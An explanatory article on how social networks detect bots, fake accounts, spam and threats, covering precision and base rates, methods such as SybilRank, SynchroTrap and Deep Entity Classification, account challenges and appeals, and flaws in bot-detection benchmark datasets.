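# Automated detection of bots, spam and threats on social networks, and why satire is hard to tell from a threat

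## What are platforms trying to detect, and how is a detector judged?

Automated detection on social networks uses software to find accounts and posts that break a platform's rules, without a person having to read everything. Large networks such as Facebook, Instagram and X depend on it because of the volume of content. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), people and programs produced hundreds of billions of pieces of content on Facebook and Instagram in three months, and Meta, which owns both networks, removed less than 1% of it. The usual tool is a classifier, a program that scores each account or post on how well it fits a category such as "bot" or "threat". Most classifiers learn from examples that people have labelled.

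Public debate tends to confuse automated accounts, inauthentic accounts, spam and threats, which need to be considered separately. In *Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research*, Cresci, Yang and colleagues (2023) note that scholars, journalists and policymakers use "bot" almost interchangeably with half a dozen related terms.

### Four categories that overlap only in part

A bot is an account whose posts or actions come mainly from software, whatever its purpose. Cresci and colleagues use a slightly wider definition that covers accounts that are "totally or partially automated". They prefer this test to one based on malice, which is largely a matter of opinion, because automation is a matter of fact. Many bots are useful. X's *About automated account labels* gives the examples of bots that help people find vaccine appointments and bots that provide early warning of disasters.

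A bot can read a seismic feed and post an alert for every tremor. X expressly allows earthquake alerts because they have "public safety value", provided the owner switches on an "Automated" label, names the operator in the bio and links the bot to an account that a human manages. A perfect bot detector would still flag such a bot, even though it deceives nobody, so a platform that banned every account its detector flagged would remove the earthquake alerts too.

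An inauthentic account deceives others about who runs it or why. Meta's *Inauthentic Behavior* policy prohibits using such accounts to mislead people about the identity or origin of whoever is behind them, or to evade enforcement. The policy applies regardless of content or ideology, and whether or not the accounts are automated. Someone paid to argue about an election under six invented names, typing every word, runs six inauthentic accounts and no bots. Real operations can be similar. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) describes an Iranian network with one tier of "creator" personas, including fake political scientists, and a second tier of accounts that spread the creators' posts. In an earlier case, Meta found Russian operators using freelance social media managers in Africa who did not realise what they were part of.

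A pseudonym alone does not make an account inauthentic. X's *Authenticity* (2025) permits pseudonymous accounts, and parody accounts if they are clearly labelled. But it lists unauthorised automation next to fake personas under "inauthentic accounts", which helps explain why people confuse automation with fake personas.

Hacked accounts don't fit neatly into the categories. X lists the usual causes as weak or reused passwords, malware, a compromised network, and login details given to a malicious app. The profile, friends and old photographs are genuine, but the account now deceives its followers about who runs it, whether the thief posts by hand or by script. A detector that looks for newly made fake profiles will find little suspicious about it. The clue, if there is one, is a sudden change in the account's usual activity.

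Spam is unwanted content or activity repeated in bulk, usually for money. People can also produce it by hand. Meta's *Spam* policy bars posting, sharing or creating accounts at very high frequencies "either manually or automatically", along with buying and selling likes, and X forbids paying others to inflate follower counts. A shopkeeper who pastes the same link under three hundred strangers' posts is spamming, even under a real name and without software. The earthquake bot may post far more than the shopkeeper and still not be spamming, because its followers asked for its posts.

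Meta's *Violence and Incitement* policy defines threats broadly, as statements or visuals "representing an intention, aspiration, or call for violence against a target". Meta does not remove everything that fits this definition. Because people often threaten violence in casual and non-serious ways, it tries to use language and context to identify the credible threats. Satire, which is mockery not meant literally, is one reason this is hard. Suppose a man posts once, from his own account and under his own name, that he will be waiting outside his former manager's house tonight with a gun, and he means it. Every bot detector and spam filter on the platform would correctly let the post through, because it is neither automated nor spam.

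### An account over months, a message in a moment

Bot detection relies on an account's behaviour over time. A person or a bot could have written a single post reading "Magnitude 4.3, 20 km offshore", but an account that publishes eleven thousand such posts, at all hours, each within seconds of a seismic reading, is almost certainly automated. Detectors use profiles, posting behaviour, connections to other accounts and language habits, as Cresci and colleagues describe. Some also compare groups of accounts, because bots run by the same operator tend to share quirks. A platform that is unsure can wait for more evidence or test the account. X, for example, locks accounts that show suspicious levels of activity and asks the user to provide a phone number or solve a puzzle.

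Threat detection requires judging what a single message means. "I'm going to kill you" may come from a brother who has just lost a video game or from an estranged husband. The difference is in the context, which is everything beyond the words that bears on their meaning, including the speaker, audience, thread, history, place and events. An account's past can be part of that context, but a normal posting rhythm doesn't show that a message is harmless, since people who make threats mostly have normal accounts. Waiting for more evidence is also riskier with threats, because the next piece of evidence may be the violence itself. A puzzle or phone check can't establish whether somebody was serious.

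So a platform can be very good at one of these tasks and poor at the other. But the same measures apply to both, and they produce results that surprise people.

### Scores, thresholds and the four outcomes

A bot detector normally gives an account a score, typically between 0 and 1, and someone has to choose the threshold above which the platform or researcher will act. Ng, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *FATe of Bots*, report that many academic systems set the threshold at 0.7 and others at 0.5. An account that scores 0.6 would therefore be labelled human in some studies and a bot in others. Lowering the threshold catches more bots but also mislabels more people as bots. Ng and colleagues reasonably object that a yes-or-no label hides the detector's uncertainty.

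A false positive is a genuine account or harmless post that the system wrongly flags, and it can have serious consequences for the user. Ng and colleagues collected 41 Reddit posts from people who said that Instagram, Facebook or X had taken them for bots. Thirty described consequences, and in 17 of those cases the user could not get into the account. Nine mentioned appealing, of whom five had found no way to do it and four had received no answer. Because the researchers searched specifically for complaints, these figures illustrate how false positives affect users but can't be used to estimate how often they happen.

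Suppose a platform receives 10 million posts in a day and 100 of them are real threats, meaning their authors intend them seriously. Its classifier catches 95 of the 100 and wrongly flags 1% of the other posts.

| Illustrative figures | Classifier flags the post | Classifier lets it through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real threat | 95 (caught) | 5 (missed) | 100 |
| Harmless post | 99,999 (false positives) | 9,899,901 | 9,999,900 |
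| Total | 100,094 | 9,899,906 | 10,000,000 |

Recall is the share of real threats that the system catches, here 95 out of 100, or 95%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless posts that it wrongly flags, here 1%. Precision is the share of flagged posts that really are threats, here only 95 out of 100,094, or about 0.1%. A reviewer would find roughly one real threat in every 1,050 flagged posts. At half a minute per post, reviewing one day's queue would take more than a hundred people a full shift.

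### Why rare things are hard to find

The trouble comes from the base rate, which is how common the thing sought is among everything examined. In the example it is one post in 100,000. Recall and the false positive rate each describe one row of the table, so they stay the same however many threats there are. Precision runs down a column and mixes the two rows, and when one row is a hundred thousand times longer than the other, a small slip in the long row swamps complete success in the short one. In general:

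precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ (recall × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

If engineers cut the false positive rate a hundredfold, to 0.01%, without losing any recall, the classifier would wrongly flag about 1,000 posts instead of 100,000. Precision would rise to 95 out of 1,095, or about 9%, so about ten of every eleven flags would still be wrong. For half the flags to be right, the false positive rate would have to fall to about one in 105,000, which is close to the base rate. The same rule of thumb applies whenever recall is high. Assuming that recall stays the same is optimistic, because the simplest way to cut false positives is to raise the threshold, which also lets more real threats through.

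The same classifier's precision changes with the base rate. Meta (2026) estimated that fake accounts made up about 5% of Facebook's daily active people in the last quarter of 2025. Such estimates are open to dispute, but at that base rate, a classifier with 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate would have a precision of about 83%. Platforms seem to handle fake accounts well and threats badly, and much of that gap could come from the difference in base rates, even if the two were equally hard to recognise.

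Overall accuracy, the share of decisions that are correct, is nearly useless for something this rare. The classifier in the table is right about 99.0% of the time, but a program that flagged nothing would be right 99.999% of the time.

The first classifier is still useful. It narrows the search from 10 million posts to 100,000, and threats are about 95 times as concentrated in the smaller set. Whether 0.1% precision is tolerable depends on what happens after a post is flagged. It may be tolerable if a second program or a person then examines the post more closely, but it is not if the flag leads directly to a ban or a call to the police.

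### What the published figures measure

A detector's reported error rate depends heavily on the denominator. For the third quarter of 2025, Meta reported that it had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content on Facebook and Instagram, and that about one removal in ten was a mistake. The first figure divides the mistaken removals by everything posted, which is close to a false positive rate. The second divides the same mistakes by all removals, which gives one minus precision. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts precision at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of June 2026.

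Those figures can't be compared directly with the 0.1% in the worked example, and they don't show that Meta has solved the problem. They are averages over many kinds of violation, so we can learn little from them about threats in particular. They also measure removals, which can involve human reviewers, whereas the 0.1% describes the raw output of one classifier. The figures also fluctuate. Meta acknowledged that a bug more than doubled the number of false positives for a very brief period in late 2025.

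A detector can have high precision and still miss nearly every threat. If a platform removed only the most blatant one in every twenty threats, its precision would be very high but its recall would be 5%. Recall is much harder to measure than precision because it requires counting the threats that nobody caught. At the illustrative base rate of one real threat per 100,000 posts, a team would have to label about 10 million randomly sampled posts to find a hundred threats to test against.

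All of these measures depend on ground truth, the labels that researchers treat as correct when they train or test a classifier. To calculate its precision figure, Meta has people label samples of its decisions. Sometimes two people label the same sample and a third breaks ties, but Meta admits that labellers make mistakes in both directions. When threats are rare, even careful labellers can distort the results. If they mistook one harmless post in 10,000 for a threat, they would add about 1,000 false threats to the 100 real ones in the example.

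Bot labels have their own weaknesses. Ng and colleagues point out that many datasets take them from account suspensions or rules of thumb, so a detector trained on them may learn to repeat a platform's past mistakes. Definitions of a bot also differ. Cresci and colleagues cite "cyborgs", accounts that are partly automated and partly controlled by a human. If a detector's makers count cyborgs as bots and an outside evaluator labels them human, the detector's false positive rate goes up even though it works as its makers intended. Whether an account is a bot is at least a fact that whoever runs it knows, but to label a threat, labellers have to work out what the author meant from the post and whatever context they can see.

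## How do platforms find fake accounts and spam?

Platforms first run checks that use few resources on every account, then keep the more demanding checks for accounts that are hard to judge. The most detailed public descriptions come from papers published between 2012 and 2021 about systems at Facebook and at Tuenti, then Spain's largest social network. These papers describe past systems and can't be relied on as a guide to the current software, because Meta reported in 2026 that it had begun to deploy more advanced AI systems for enforcement. But the order of the checks depends on what a platform can know about an account at each stage, and that has probably changed less than the models.

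| Step | What goes in | What the platform computes | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-up | Network address, device, contact details, other registrations from the same source | Simple rules and a quick score | A new account, a block or a challenge |
| Limits on activity | Counts of friend requests, posts and links | Comparison with fixed limits and lists of known bad links | Normal service, a delay or a refusal |
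| Behavioural scoring | Profile, timing, content and connections | A classifier's score | A level of suspicion |
| Comparison with other accounts | Friendships, shared devices, simultaneous actions | Trust, overlap, or statistics about neighbouring accounts | A ranked list, a cluster of suspects or a better score |
| Challenge | Puzzle answer, phone code or identity document | Pass or fail, and the time taken | Restored access, a further challenge or suspension |
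| Appeal | The user's objection and the account's record | A human reviewer's judgement | A restored account or a final suspension, and a new training label |

### Sign-up and limits on activity

Suppose someone registers 500 accounts to advertise a diet pill. The accounts have done nothing yet, so the platform has to rely on the network address, the device, the contact details and other activity from the same source. Five hundred registrations from one address in an afternoon suggest a script, and *Deep Entity Classification* (Xu, Goossen and colleagues, 2021) describes such batch creation as a common pattern among fake accounts. This check misses operators who spread registrations over many devices and addresses, as well as accounts that criminals steal from their owners later. It can also block genuine people who share an address, for instance on a university network.

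Meta says it blocks millions of attempts to create fake accounts every day and detects millions more fake accounts, often within minutes of their creation. Its published totals exclude the blocked attempts. Meta (2026) reported action against 692 million fake accounts on Facebook in the third quarter of 2025 and 1.1 billion in the fourth. Facebook has roughly three billion monthly users, so if 5% of the accounts active each day were fake, there were at most about 150 million active fakes on any day. Most of the 1.1 billion probably lasted only briefly or did very little. The rise between the two quarters could equally mean that detection improved or that people tried to create more fakes.

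Platforms check accounts that get through sign-up against fixed rules. Xu and colleagues give the examples of sending friend requests too quickly, having several posts deleted as spam, and distributing links to known phishing sites, which trick people into giving away their passwords. The platform counts how often an account does something, and slows or stops the account if the count exceeds a limit. These rules are easy to evaluate and take little computing power, but they let some abuse happen before they trigger, and engineers set them cautiously to avoid false positives. If the limit were 50 friend requests an hour, an operator who worked this out could have each of the 500 accounts send 49, or 24,500 an hour in total, without breaking the rule. A new user who tried to add everyone in their school year in one evening would hit the limit.

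### Scoring an account on its own features

Platforms usually then score accounts with a supervised classifier, which has learned from labelled accounts. Engineers first turn each account into a row of numbers, called features. Common examples are account age, follower count, bursts of activity, daily rhythm, position in the network, comment length and use of hashtags (Badami, Mateos and colleagues, 2026, *A Hybrid Approach Combining Network Analysis and Deep Learning*).

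Xu and colleagues, most of whom worked at Facebook, used a conventional model of this kind as a baseline. It had about 100 behavioural features and combined 200 decision trees. A decision tree is a branching set of yes-or-no tests, such as whether an account is less than a week old and whether it has sent more than 200 friend requests. Training adds the trees one at a time, each correcting some of the errors that remain, and the trees' combined output is the account's score.

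They tested the baseline on accounts that had already passed the sign-up and login checks. It scored a random abusive account higher than a random genuine one about 81% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Its precision, the share of flagged accounts that were actually abusive, stayed below 95% at every threshold, even though half the accounts in the test were abusive. Precision would be lower in real use, where abusive accounts are much rarer.

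In one experiment, an early supervised spam detector had a feature recording whether the user had posted a link. Spammers post links far more often than other people do, so this feature dominated the score, and the detector flagged almost everyone who posted a link. Spammers could also evade it easily by putting the web address in a photo instead. Supervised scoring therefore tends to miss abusive accounts that copy ordinary behaviour and to flag genuine users who share a superficial trait with spammers.

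Engineers can make imitation harder by using more than activity totals. *TIES* (2020) presents a Facebook model that learns from the sequence of an account's interactions as well as from its fixed characteristics. Two accounts may each have sent 40 messages and joined ten groups, but one may have joined all ten groups first and then posted the same offer in each. A patient operator can still imitate a sequence, but the other three methods use information that a single account's operator can't control so easily.

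### Spreading trust through friendships

*Aiding the Detection of Fake Accounts in Large Scale Social Online Services* (Cao, Sirivianos and colleagues, 2012) presents SybilRank, a method that ranks accounts by how likely they are to be fake. Researchers call an account a "Sybil" if it is one of many fake identities controlled by the same person. SybilRank assumes that fakes have relatively few friendships with genuine users, even if they have many with one another, because a friendship needs someone else's consent while a profile can be invented alone.

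A random walk through a social network can start at an account known to be genuine, move to one of its friends at random, then to one of that friend's friends, and so on. If few friendships lead from the genuine part of the network to the fake part, a short walk will probably stay among genuine accounts. A very long walk will reach every part of the network, and its starting point will no longer affect where it is likely to end. SybilRank computes the result of all possible short walks at once.

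Staff first check a small number of accounts by hand, and the program divides a fixed amount of "trust" among those that pass. In each round, every account splits its trust equally among its friends and receives a share from each of them:

new trust of an account = sum, over its friends, of (friend's old trust ÷ friend's number of friends)

The program stops after a number of rounds proportional to the logarithm of the network's size, or roughly twenty for a network of 11 million accounts. It then divides each account's trust by its number of friends, because accounts collect more trust simply by having more friends. Finally, it ranks all accounts by trust per friend, with the most suspicious at the bottom.

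Cao and colleagues illustrate this with a network of five genuine and four fake accounts, in which only one friendship joins the two groups. Two genuine accounts start with 324 units of trust each, 648 in all. The one with three friends gives each of them 108 units, and the one with two friends gives each of them 162. After four rounds, the genuine accounts hold 550 units and the fakes 98. Per friend, the genuine accounts have between 30 and 48 units and the fakes between 5 and 18, so any cut-off between 18 and 30 separates the two groups. The walks have to be short because after more than 50 rounds every account has 27 units per friend, and the ranking no longer distinguishes fake accounts from genuine ones.

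The method is weaker when genuine users befriend fakes. In the example, the fake with 18 units per friend has befriended a genuine user, whose own score is only 30. More friendships of this kind would close the gap. Cao and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, the number of fakes that outrank genuine users is at most proportional to the number of such friendships times the logarithm of the network's size. This limits what an operator can gain from creating more fakes, but only while genuine users reject most of their friend requests.

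The researchers tested SybilRank on an August 2011 snapshot of Tuenti's network, which had 11 million accounts. All 2,000 accounts they inspected at the very bottom of the list were fake. Judging by samples of 100 from each block of 50,000, about 90% of the lowest 200,000 were fake. Only about 5% of the accounts that Tuenti's staff inspected because of user reports were fake. The researchers estimated that staff could review the 200,000 accounts in about 570 hours, but would need about 10,300 hours to find as many fakes through user reports.

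This is good evidence that the method saves reviewers' time, but outsiders can't calculate what share of all fakes it found, because Tuenti kept the total confidential. The share of fakes fell abruptly above the 200,000 lowest-ranked accounts, to about 50% and then 10%. Tuenti was also a favourable setting, because people could join only by invitation and every new fake had at least one connection. On the Chinese network RenRen, by contrast, an earlier team found that 70% of the fakes it detected had no links to other fakes.

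SybilRank misses fakes that have befriended many genuine users, as well as hacked accounts, whose friendships are real. It also wrongly gives low ranks to new users and to people whose circle has few connections to the rest of the network. To reduce these errors at Tuenti, the researchers postponed judgement on very recent accounts and placed trusted starting points in many different communities. Boshmaf (2016) reported that a successor called Íntegro, which also predicts which genuine users are likely to befriend fakes, achieved up to ten times SybilRank's precision at Tuenti. A precision of 90% cannot increase tenfold, so SybilRank's precision must have been around 10% or lower in at least part of that comparison. SybilRank also needs friendships to be mutual, so it doesn't carry over directly to networks where anyone can follow anyone.

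### Finding accounts that act together

SybilRank would be little help if our diet-pill seller bought hacked accounts with years of real friendships. But the seller still has to use the accounts, usually with limited equipment and before a deadline. *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2014) describes a real case in which 450 Facebook accounts uploaded photos promoting diet pills. Over a week, the accounts switched among a small set of network addresses and posted at similar times. In comparison, 450 ordinary users uploaded photos at scattered times across the week and from many more addresses.

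Their system, SynchroTrap, records three facts about each action: who did it, when, and one thing that is costly for the attacker to vary. This can be the network address that the action came from or the page it was meant to promote. Two accounts' actions match if they involve the same address or page and fall within a set time of each other, such as an hour. For each pair of accounts, the system then calculates the overlap between their sets of actions, A and B:

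similarity = |A ∩ B| ÷ |A ∪ B|

The top of the fraction counts the matching actions, and the bottom counts all distinct actions by either account. Say two accounts each liked 100 pages in a week, and 80 of those likes match. They have 100 + 100 − 80 = 120 distinct actions, so their similarity is 80/120, or 0.67. Two genuine users who each liked 100 pages, including three that they both liked within an hour of each other, would score 3/197, or about 0.015. If the seller's second account repeated every like of the first two hours later, the score would drop to zero, because no likes would fall within the one-hour limit.

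SynchroTrap links every pair of accounts whose similarity score is above a threshold, then treats each group of directly or indirectly linked accounts as a cluster. An account joins a cluster if it resembles just one member, so two accounts with no matching actions can end up together through a third. This helps the system find operators who use their accounts in shifts, but it could also include a legitimate account. Facebook therefore ignored clusters of fewer than 200 accounts, because it had found that nearly all the accounts in larger ones were malicious.

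In August 2013 the system found 1,156 campaigns on Facebook and Instagram, involving more than two million accounts. Security staff inspected random samples and confirmed that at least 99% of the accounts were malicious in each of the five kinds of activity the system covered. Where Facebook could compare the results with those of its existing systems, at least 70% of the accounts had not been detected before. However, this precision comes from large and conspicuous campaigns, and the figures don't measure how many smaller or better-disguised campaigns the system missed.

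Many of those "malicious" accounts apparently belonged to real people who had lost control of them. Among accounts caught installing rogue apps, staff attributed about 43% to malware and another 21% to social engineering, where attackers had tricked the owners. Only 29% were fake from the start. Counting the stolen accounts as correct detections is reasonable, since they were doing harm, but simply deleting them would punish the victims. Facebook cancelled only the actions that matched those of the rest of the cluster, to protect what the owners had done themselves.

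SynchroTrap misses groups of fewer than 200 accounts and operators who stagger their actions. It can also miss short bursts of intense activity, which Facebook left to other systems. Cao and colleagues proved an upper limit on how many accounts can escape detection while acting on the same page or address, but it has little practical value because their own example figures of one-hour windows over a week give a limit of about 10⁴⁹ accounts. Attackers are constrained instead by the extra time and addresses they need to stagger their actions.

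It could wrongly catch real people who act at the same time, such as a fan club that likes every new post within minutes. It could also catch people who share an internet connection, since a few IP addresses each served more than 100,000 Facebook users a day. Facebook kept its thresholds secret, so outsiders can't work out how often this happened.

### Judging an account by its surroundings

Deep Entity Classification, which Xu and colleagues describe, again uses supervised scoring, but with features of the people and objects around an account instead of the account's own. An operator can decide how many friend requests an account sends, but not how many its friends have sent. "Deep" refers to this outward search through the network, although the system also uses a deep neural network.

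The computation starts from an account and collects information about its connections: friends, groups, photos, devices and network addresses. It then usually goes one step further, for example to other accounts that have used the same device. At each step it randomly samples up to 50 neighbours to limit the processing required. For numbers such as account age, it calculates statistics like the average, the minimum and the 75th percentile. For categories such as country, it calculates how varied they are and what share the most common one has. This produces more than 20,000 features per account. The seller could leave the 500 accounts unused for a year to make them look mature, but one feature might still show that most of the accounts registered from the same network address have sent identical links.

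With so many features, the system needs far more labelled examples than people can provide. Facebook's reviewers had labelled 240,000 accounts for training. The engineers added more than 30 million "approximate" labels from user reports, automatic rules and known attacks. Reviewers checked a sample of these and found that 90% to 95% were correct. A neural network first trained on the approximate labels to predict four types of abusive account (fake, hacked, spamming and scamming), and in the process learned to compress the 20,000 features into a few dozen numbers. The engineers then trained a small set of decision trees on those numbers, using only the human labels, and the trees produced the final score.

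On the hard cases that had passed earlier checks, the full system caught 50% of abusive accounts at a precision of 95%. With only the first stage of training, it caught 22%. Once the system was in use, the engineers estimated that abusive accounts made up 3.8% of active accounts and would have made up 5.2% without it, a 27% reduction on top of what Facebook's other defences achieved. Over two years, the system led to the removal of hundreds of millions of accounts. Its precision in use stayed above 97% throughout the month for which the engineers report it.

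The 50% figure may overstate how many abusive accounts the system caught in practice, because half of the accounts in that test were abusive. The test results imply a false positive rate of about 2.6%. If only 5.2% of accounts were abusive, the same threshold would give a precision of about 51%. Facebook measured a precision of over 97% in practice, so it presumably used a stricter threshold, which would also have caught fewer abusive accounts. The 27% reduction suggests that the system found about a quarter of the abusive accounts that everything else had missed, rather than half, which was still a large gain. But in another test, on a random sample of all accounts, the same system had a recall of 98% at 95% precision, because most abusive accounts are easy to spot. Reported accuracy is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which accounts the test included.

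The system works poorly on accounts with few connections or little activity, because there is little to measure. Its creators argue that such accounts do less harm, which is probably true of spam but less so of an account that somebody keeps in reserve. They acknowledge that an attacker could in principle get a genuine user flagged by surrounding them with fake friends, but they consider this difficult because the victim would have to accept several of the requests. People who accept requests from anyone are more exposed. The engineers also left the user's own age, gender and country out of the model, since attackers often give their fakes a young age and the model might have learned to flag young users. They admit that they can't easily find out why the system flagged a particular account, which makes its mistakes harder to correct.

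Before this system, Facebook had seen attackers adapt to new detectors within hours, but it had no such reports in the following two years. The engineers say this is because attackers can't easily change what surrounds an account. That is plausible, but the absence of reports is weak evidence, since attackers who evaded the system would have been the hardest to notice.

### Matching copies of known spam

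The methods so far judge accounts, but much spam is repetitive enough for a platform to recognise the message itself. The simplest technique is to keep a list of hashes of messages that staff or software have identified as spam. A hash is a short code that is always the same for the same input. When a new message arrives, the platform computes its hash and checks it against the list. This takes a fraction of a second and almost never confuses two different messages. But changing a single character changes the hash, so platforms usually convert the text to lower case and remove extra spaces and decorative symbols first.

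To find near-copies, a program can split each message into overlapping runs of words and apply the same overlap formula as SynchroTrap. The message "lose ten kilos in two weeks with this one pill" contains eight runs of three words. If a spammer changes "ten" to "nine", the two versions share six of their ten distinct runs, so their similarity is 0.6. An exact hash would miss the new version. A spammer who rewrites the whole sentence will defeat both techniques.

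Links are harder to vary because they have to lead somewhere. A platform can follow a shortened link through its redirections and compare the final destination with a list of known scam sites. Images need a different kind of hash that changes only slightly when somebody crops or recolours the picture. Attackers also reuse equipment, so once SynchroTrap had found a cluster of accounts, Facebook could extract the rogue apps and pages, network addresses and browser cookies the accounts shared, and use them to stop the next attack almost in real time. Xu and colleagues report that "signatures" from known waves of attacks supplied about 10% of the labels for abusive accounts in the first stage of their training.

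Matching can only find what the platform has seen before, so it misses the first copies. It also can't distinguish a spammer from somebody who quotes the spam to warn their friends, or from thousands of people pasting the same petition. A scam link may point to a hacked page on a legitimate website, and blocking the whole site would also block its genuine visitors. A match therefore works better as one input to an account's score than as enough reason for a ban.

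### Challenges, suspension and appeal

Even a very precise detector makes too many mistakes for a large platform to disable every account it flags. Kozlov, Yuen and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Changes to Fake Account Verification Systems*, calculate that on a platform with billions of users, a detector with 99% precision would still wrongly flag hundreds of thousands of people every day. Meta recently acted against 1.1 billion accounts in a quarter, or about 12 million a day. If one in a hundred of those decisions were wrong, the errors would affect about 120,000 people daily.

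Facebook therefore sent suspected fakes through a series of challenges, which Kozlov and colleagues describe. The account lost access, and a program chose a test such as a picture puzzle, a code sent to a phone or an identity check. The test could be harder if the detector was more confident that the account was fake. The platform recorded the answer and the time it took, then restored the account, set another challenge or disabled it. Twitter had a similar procedure before it became X. *Elon Musk just responded to the Twitter CEO with a poop emoji* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2022) reports that Parag Agrawal, then chief executive, said Twitter locked millions of accounts a week that could not pass such tests.

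Passing a challenge is weak evidence that an account is genuine. In August 2018, Facebook had reviewers label tens of thousands of accounts that had passed its challenges. Of the accounts that strict rules had not already identified as bots, about 41% were abusive. A person who runs fake accounts by hand can solve a puzzle and buy phone numbers. Genuine users who have changed their number or lost patience, however, may never get back into their accounts.

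Facebook responded by monitoring accounts after they had passed a challenge. Another classifier used their later behaviour, such as how long they spent reading their feed and how often other users reported them, to estimate how many fakes each version of a challenge let through. Between July 2018 and May 2019, the company ran more than 120 experiments this way and found three cases in which attackers had learned to get round a change. SynchroTrap also found repeat offenders, as between 5% and 15% of the accounts it detected were caught twice.

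Not every fake account faces suspension. Meta's definition of a fake account includes a personal profile for a pet, which should be a page instead. Facebook (2019) said it focused on abusive accounts, partly to avoid acting against good ones by mistake. Platforms can also warn people when a suspicious account contacts them. Facebook now has alerts for suspicious friend requests, according to BroBible's *Meta Announces Removal Of 11M Facebook And Instagram Scam Accounts*.

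If a user appeals, a human reviewer either restores the account or confirms the decision. Facebook used both outcomes as training labels for Deep Entity Classification, so a successful appeal could help prevent similar mistakes. But several of the users whose complaints Ng and colleagues collected had found no way to appeal. Facebook also used accounts caught by automatic rules as approximate examples of abuse in training. If a genuine user gives up after a wrongful suspension, their account may therefore become a training example of abuse and make the model more likely to flag similar accounts.

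### What outsiders can't see

Nearly every step above depends on data that only the platform has. Other users can see an account's posts and perhaps its followers, but not its device, its network address, its exact login times, or the friend requests that people ignored. *Friend or Faux* (2020) describes SybilEdge, a Facebook method that scores new accounts by whom they send friend requests to and how those people respond. After only a few requests, it could distinguish fake accounts from genuine ones quite accurately, before they had posted anything that an outsider could study.

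University teams have much less to work with than platforms do. To look for bots in the 2024 British election campaign, Badami and colleagues reverse-engineered Instagram's internal query system and collected the comments on three party leaders' posts. They found only one peer-reviewed public dataset of labelled Instagram bots, which had 1,400 accounts and a known bias. For ethical reasons, they also discarded usernames, profile pictures and biographies. The Facebook engineers had 240,000 human labels for training alone, from reviewers who could see hundreds of signals about each account. A platform can also run experiments that outsiders can't, such as sending an account a challenge or delaying action against a sample of suspected accounts to see whether they cause harm.

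This advantage makes the platforms' own claims hard to check. In May 2022, when Elon Musk disputed Twitter's estimate that fewer than 5% of its users were fake, Agrawal replied that outsiders could not reproduce it because it required private information that Twitter couldn't share. He was probably right about the data, but Twitter could have given the same reply if the estimate had been wrong.

Outsiders can be certain that activity is fake if they buy it themselves. NATO StratCom COE (2020), a research centre that studies online manipulation, bought 337,768 fake engagements, such as views and likes, on several platforms. More than 98% were still there after four weeks. Most were views, but more than 80% of the other 14,566 engagements also remained. Facebook and Twitter resisted the manipulation better than the other platforms. The test is six years old and measured purchased engagement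 rather than accounts, so we can't use it to estimate how many fakes the platforms miss today. But it does show that platforms can fail to catch fake activity even when their private data gives them far more information about it than researchers have.

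## How accurate are bot detectors, and how many accounts are bots?

Bot detectors built from public data often label more than 95% of accounts correctly in published tests, but many do little better than chance on accounts that a different team collected. Every estimate of how many accounts are bots depends on a detector or a human reviewer, and a seemingly small change in their error rate can turn an estimate of 20% into one of 8%.

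### High scores on public data

Researchers need accounts already labelled "bot" or "human" to test a detector. Most of these accounts come from a few public collections, and nearly all are from Twitter, now X. Of the 51 detectors that Ng and colleagues surveyed, 48 were trained on data from X and 43 on posts mainly in English.

*Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets* (Hays, Schutzman and colleagues, 2023) describes how researchers built these collections. Two of the most widely used are Cresci-2015 and Cresci-2017. The 2015 set combines fake followers that the researchers bought online with genuine accounts, some of whose owners had solved a puzzle to show that they were human. The 2017 set includes fake followers and several kinds of spam bots, such as accounts that promoted a candidate in Rome's 2014 mayoral election. For TwiBot-20, researchers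 started from well-known Twitter users, followed their connections outwards and paid people to label the accounts.

Detectors do very well on such data. On Cresci-2015, the detector in *FISSION* (2026) recognised 99.6% of the bots and 98.7% of the humans. *TRACE-Bot* (2026) reports accuracies of 98.5% and 97.5% on two newer datasets of bots that write with language models. Scores from two papers may not be comparable, even when both name the same dataset. The version of Cresci-2015 in *RoGBot* (2025) has 3,900 accounts, half of them bots, while the version that Hays and colleagues used has 5,308, of which 63% are bots.

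The best-known detector was Botometer, a free service that Indiana University's Observatory on Social Media started in 2014. As Elmas (2026) describes in *When Does the Public Become Suspicious of Bots?*, a user entered a Twitter account's name, and Botometer retrieved the account's recent activity and connections, calculated about a thousand features and combined the outputs of several classifiers into a score between 0 and 1. It offered one score for accounts that tweet in English and another that ignored language. Between September 2020 and June 2023, it received about 250 million queries about 99 million accounts, nearly all from researchers and developers checking long lists of accounts.

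Botometer's live service stopped in mid-2023, after Twitter restricted access to its data. The version that replaced it in September 2024 provides only past scores, so researchers can't use it to estimate how many bots X has now. But Botometer's accuracy still matters because so much research relied on tools like it. Hays and colleagues point to studies of elections, vaccines and false news, some of them in *Science*, *Nature* and *PNAS*, that used a detector to separate bots from people before the main analysis.

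### One question is nearly enough

Hays and colleagues tested whether the high scores came from good detectors or from easy data. On the datasets that bot researchers used most, they replaced the complex models with small decision trees, which classified each account using at most four yes-or-no questions. If bots are hard to recognise, such simple rules should do much worse than a neural network.

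On most datasets they did almost as well. The table gives their results for six of the eleven datasets. The last column comes from a separate experiment and shows a larger model's balanced accuracy on each dataset after training on all the others. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of bots and the share of humans that the model labels correctly, so guessing gives 50%.

| Dataset | Questions per account | Accuracy of the simple rules | Best published accuracy | Balanced accuracy after training on other datasets |
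|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cresci-2017 | 1 | 98% | about 100% | 84% |
| Cresci-2015 | up to 3 | 98% | 99% | 83% |
| TwiBot-20 | 1 | 82% | 87% | 55% |
| Caverlee-2011 | up to 2 | 91% | 99% | 57% |
| Gilani-2017 | up to 3 | 77% | 86% | 52% |
| RTbust-2019 | up to 4 | 71% | 93% | 53% |

In the Cresci-2017 dataset, at least two different questions could each label 98% of accounts correctly on their own. One was whether the account had tweeted the word "earthquake". The humans in the dataset came from an earlier project on natural disasters, in which an automated account replied to people who had tweeted that word and asked about their situation. Anyone who answered sensibly was presumably human, so the labels were probably right. But a detector trained on this data could learn to treat tweeting about earthquakes as a sign that an account is human.

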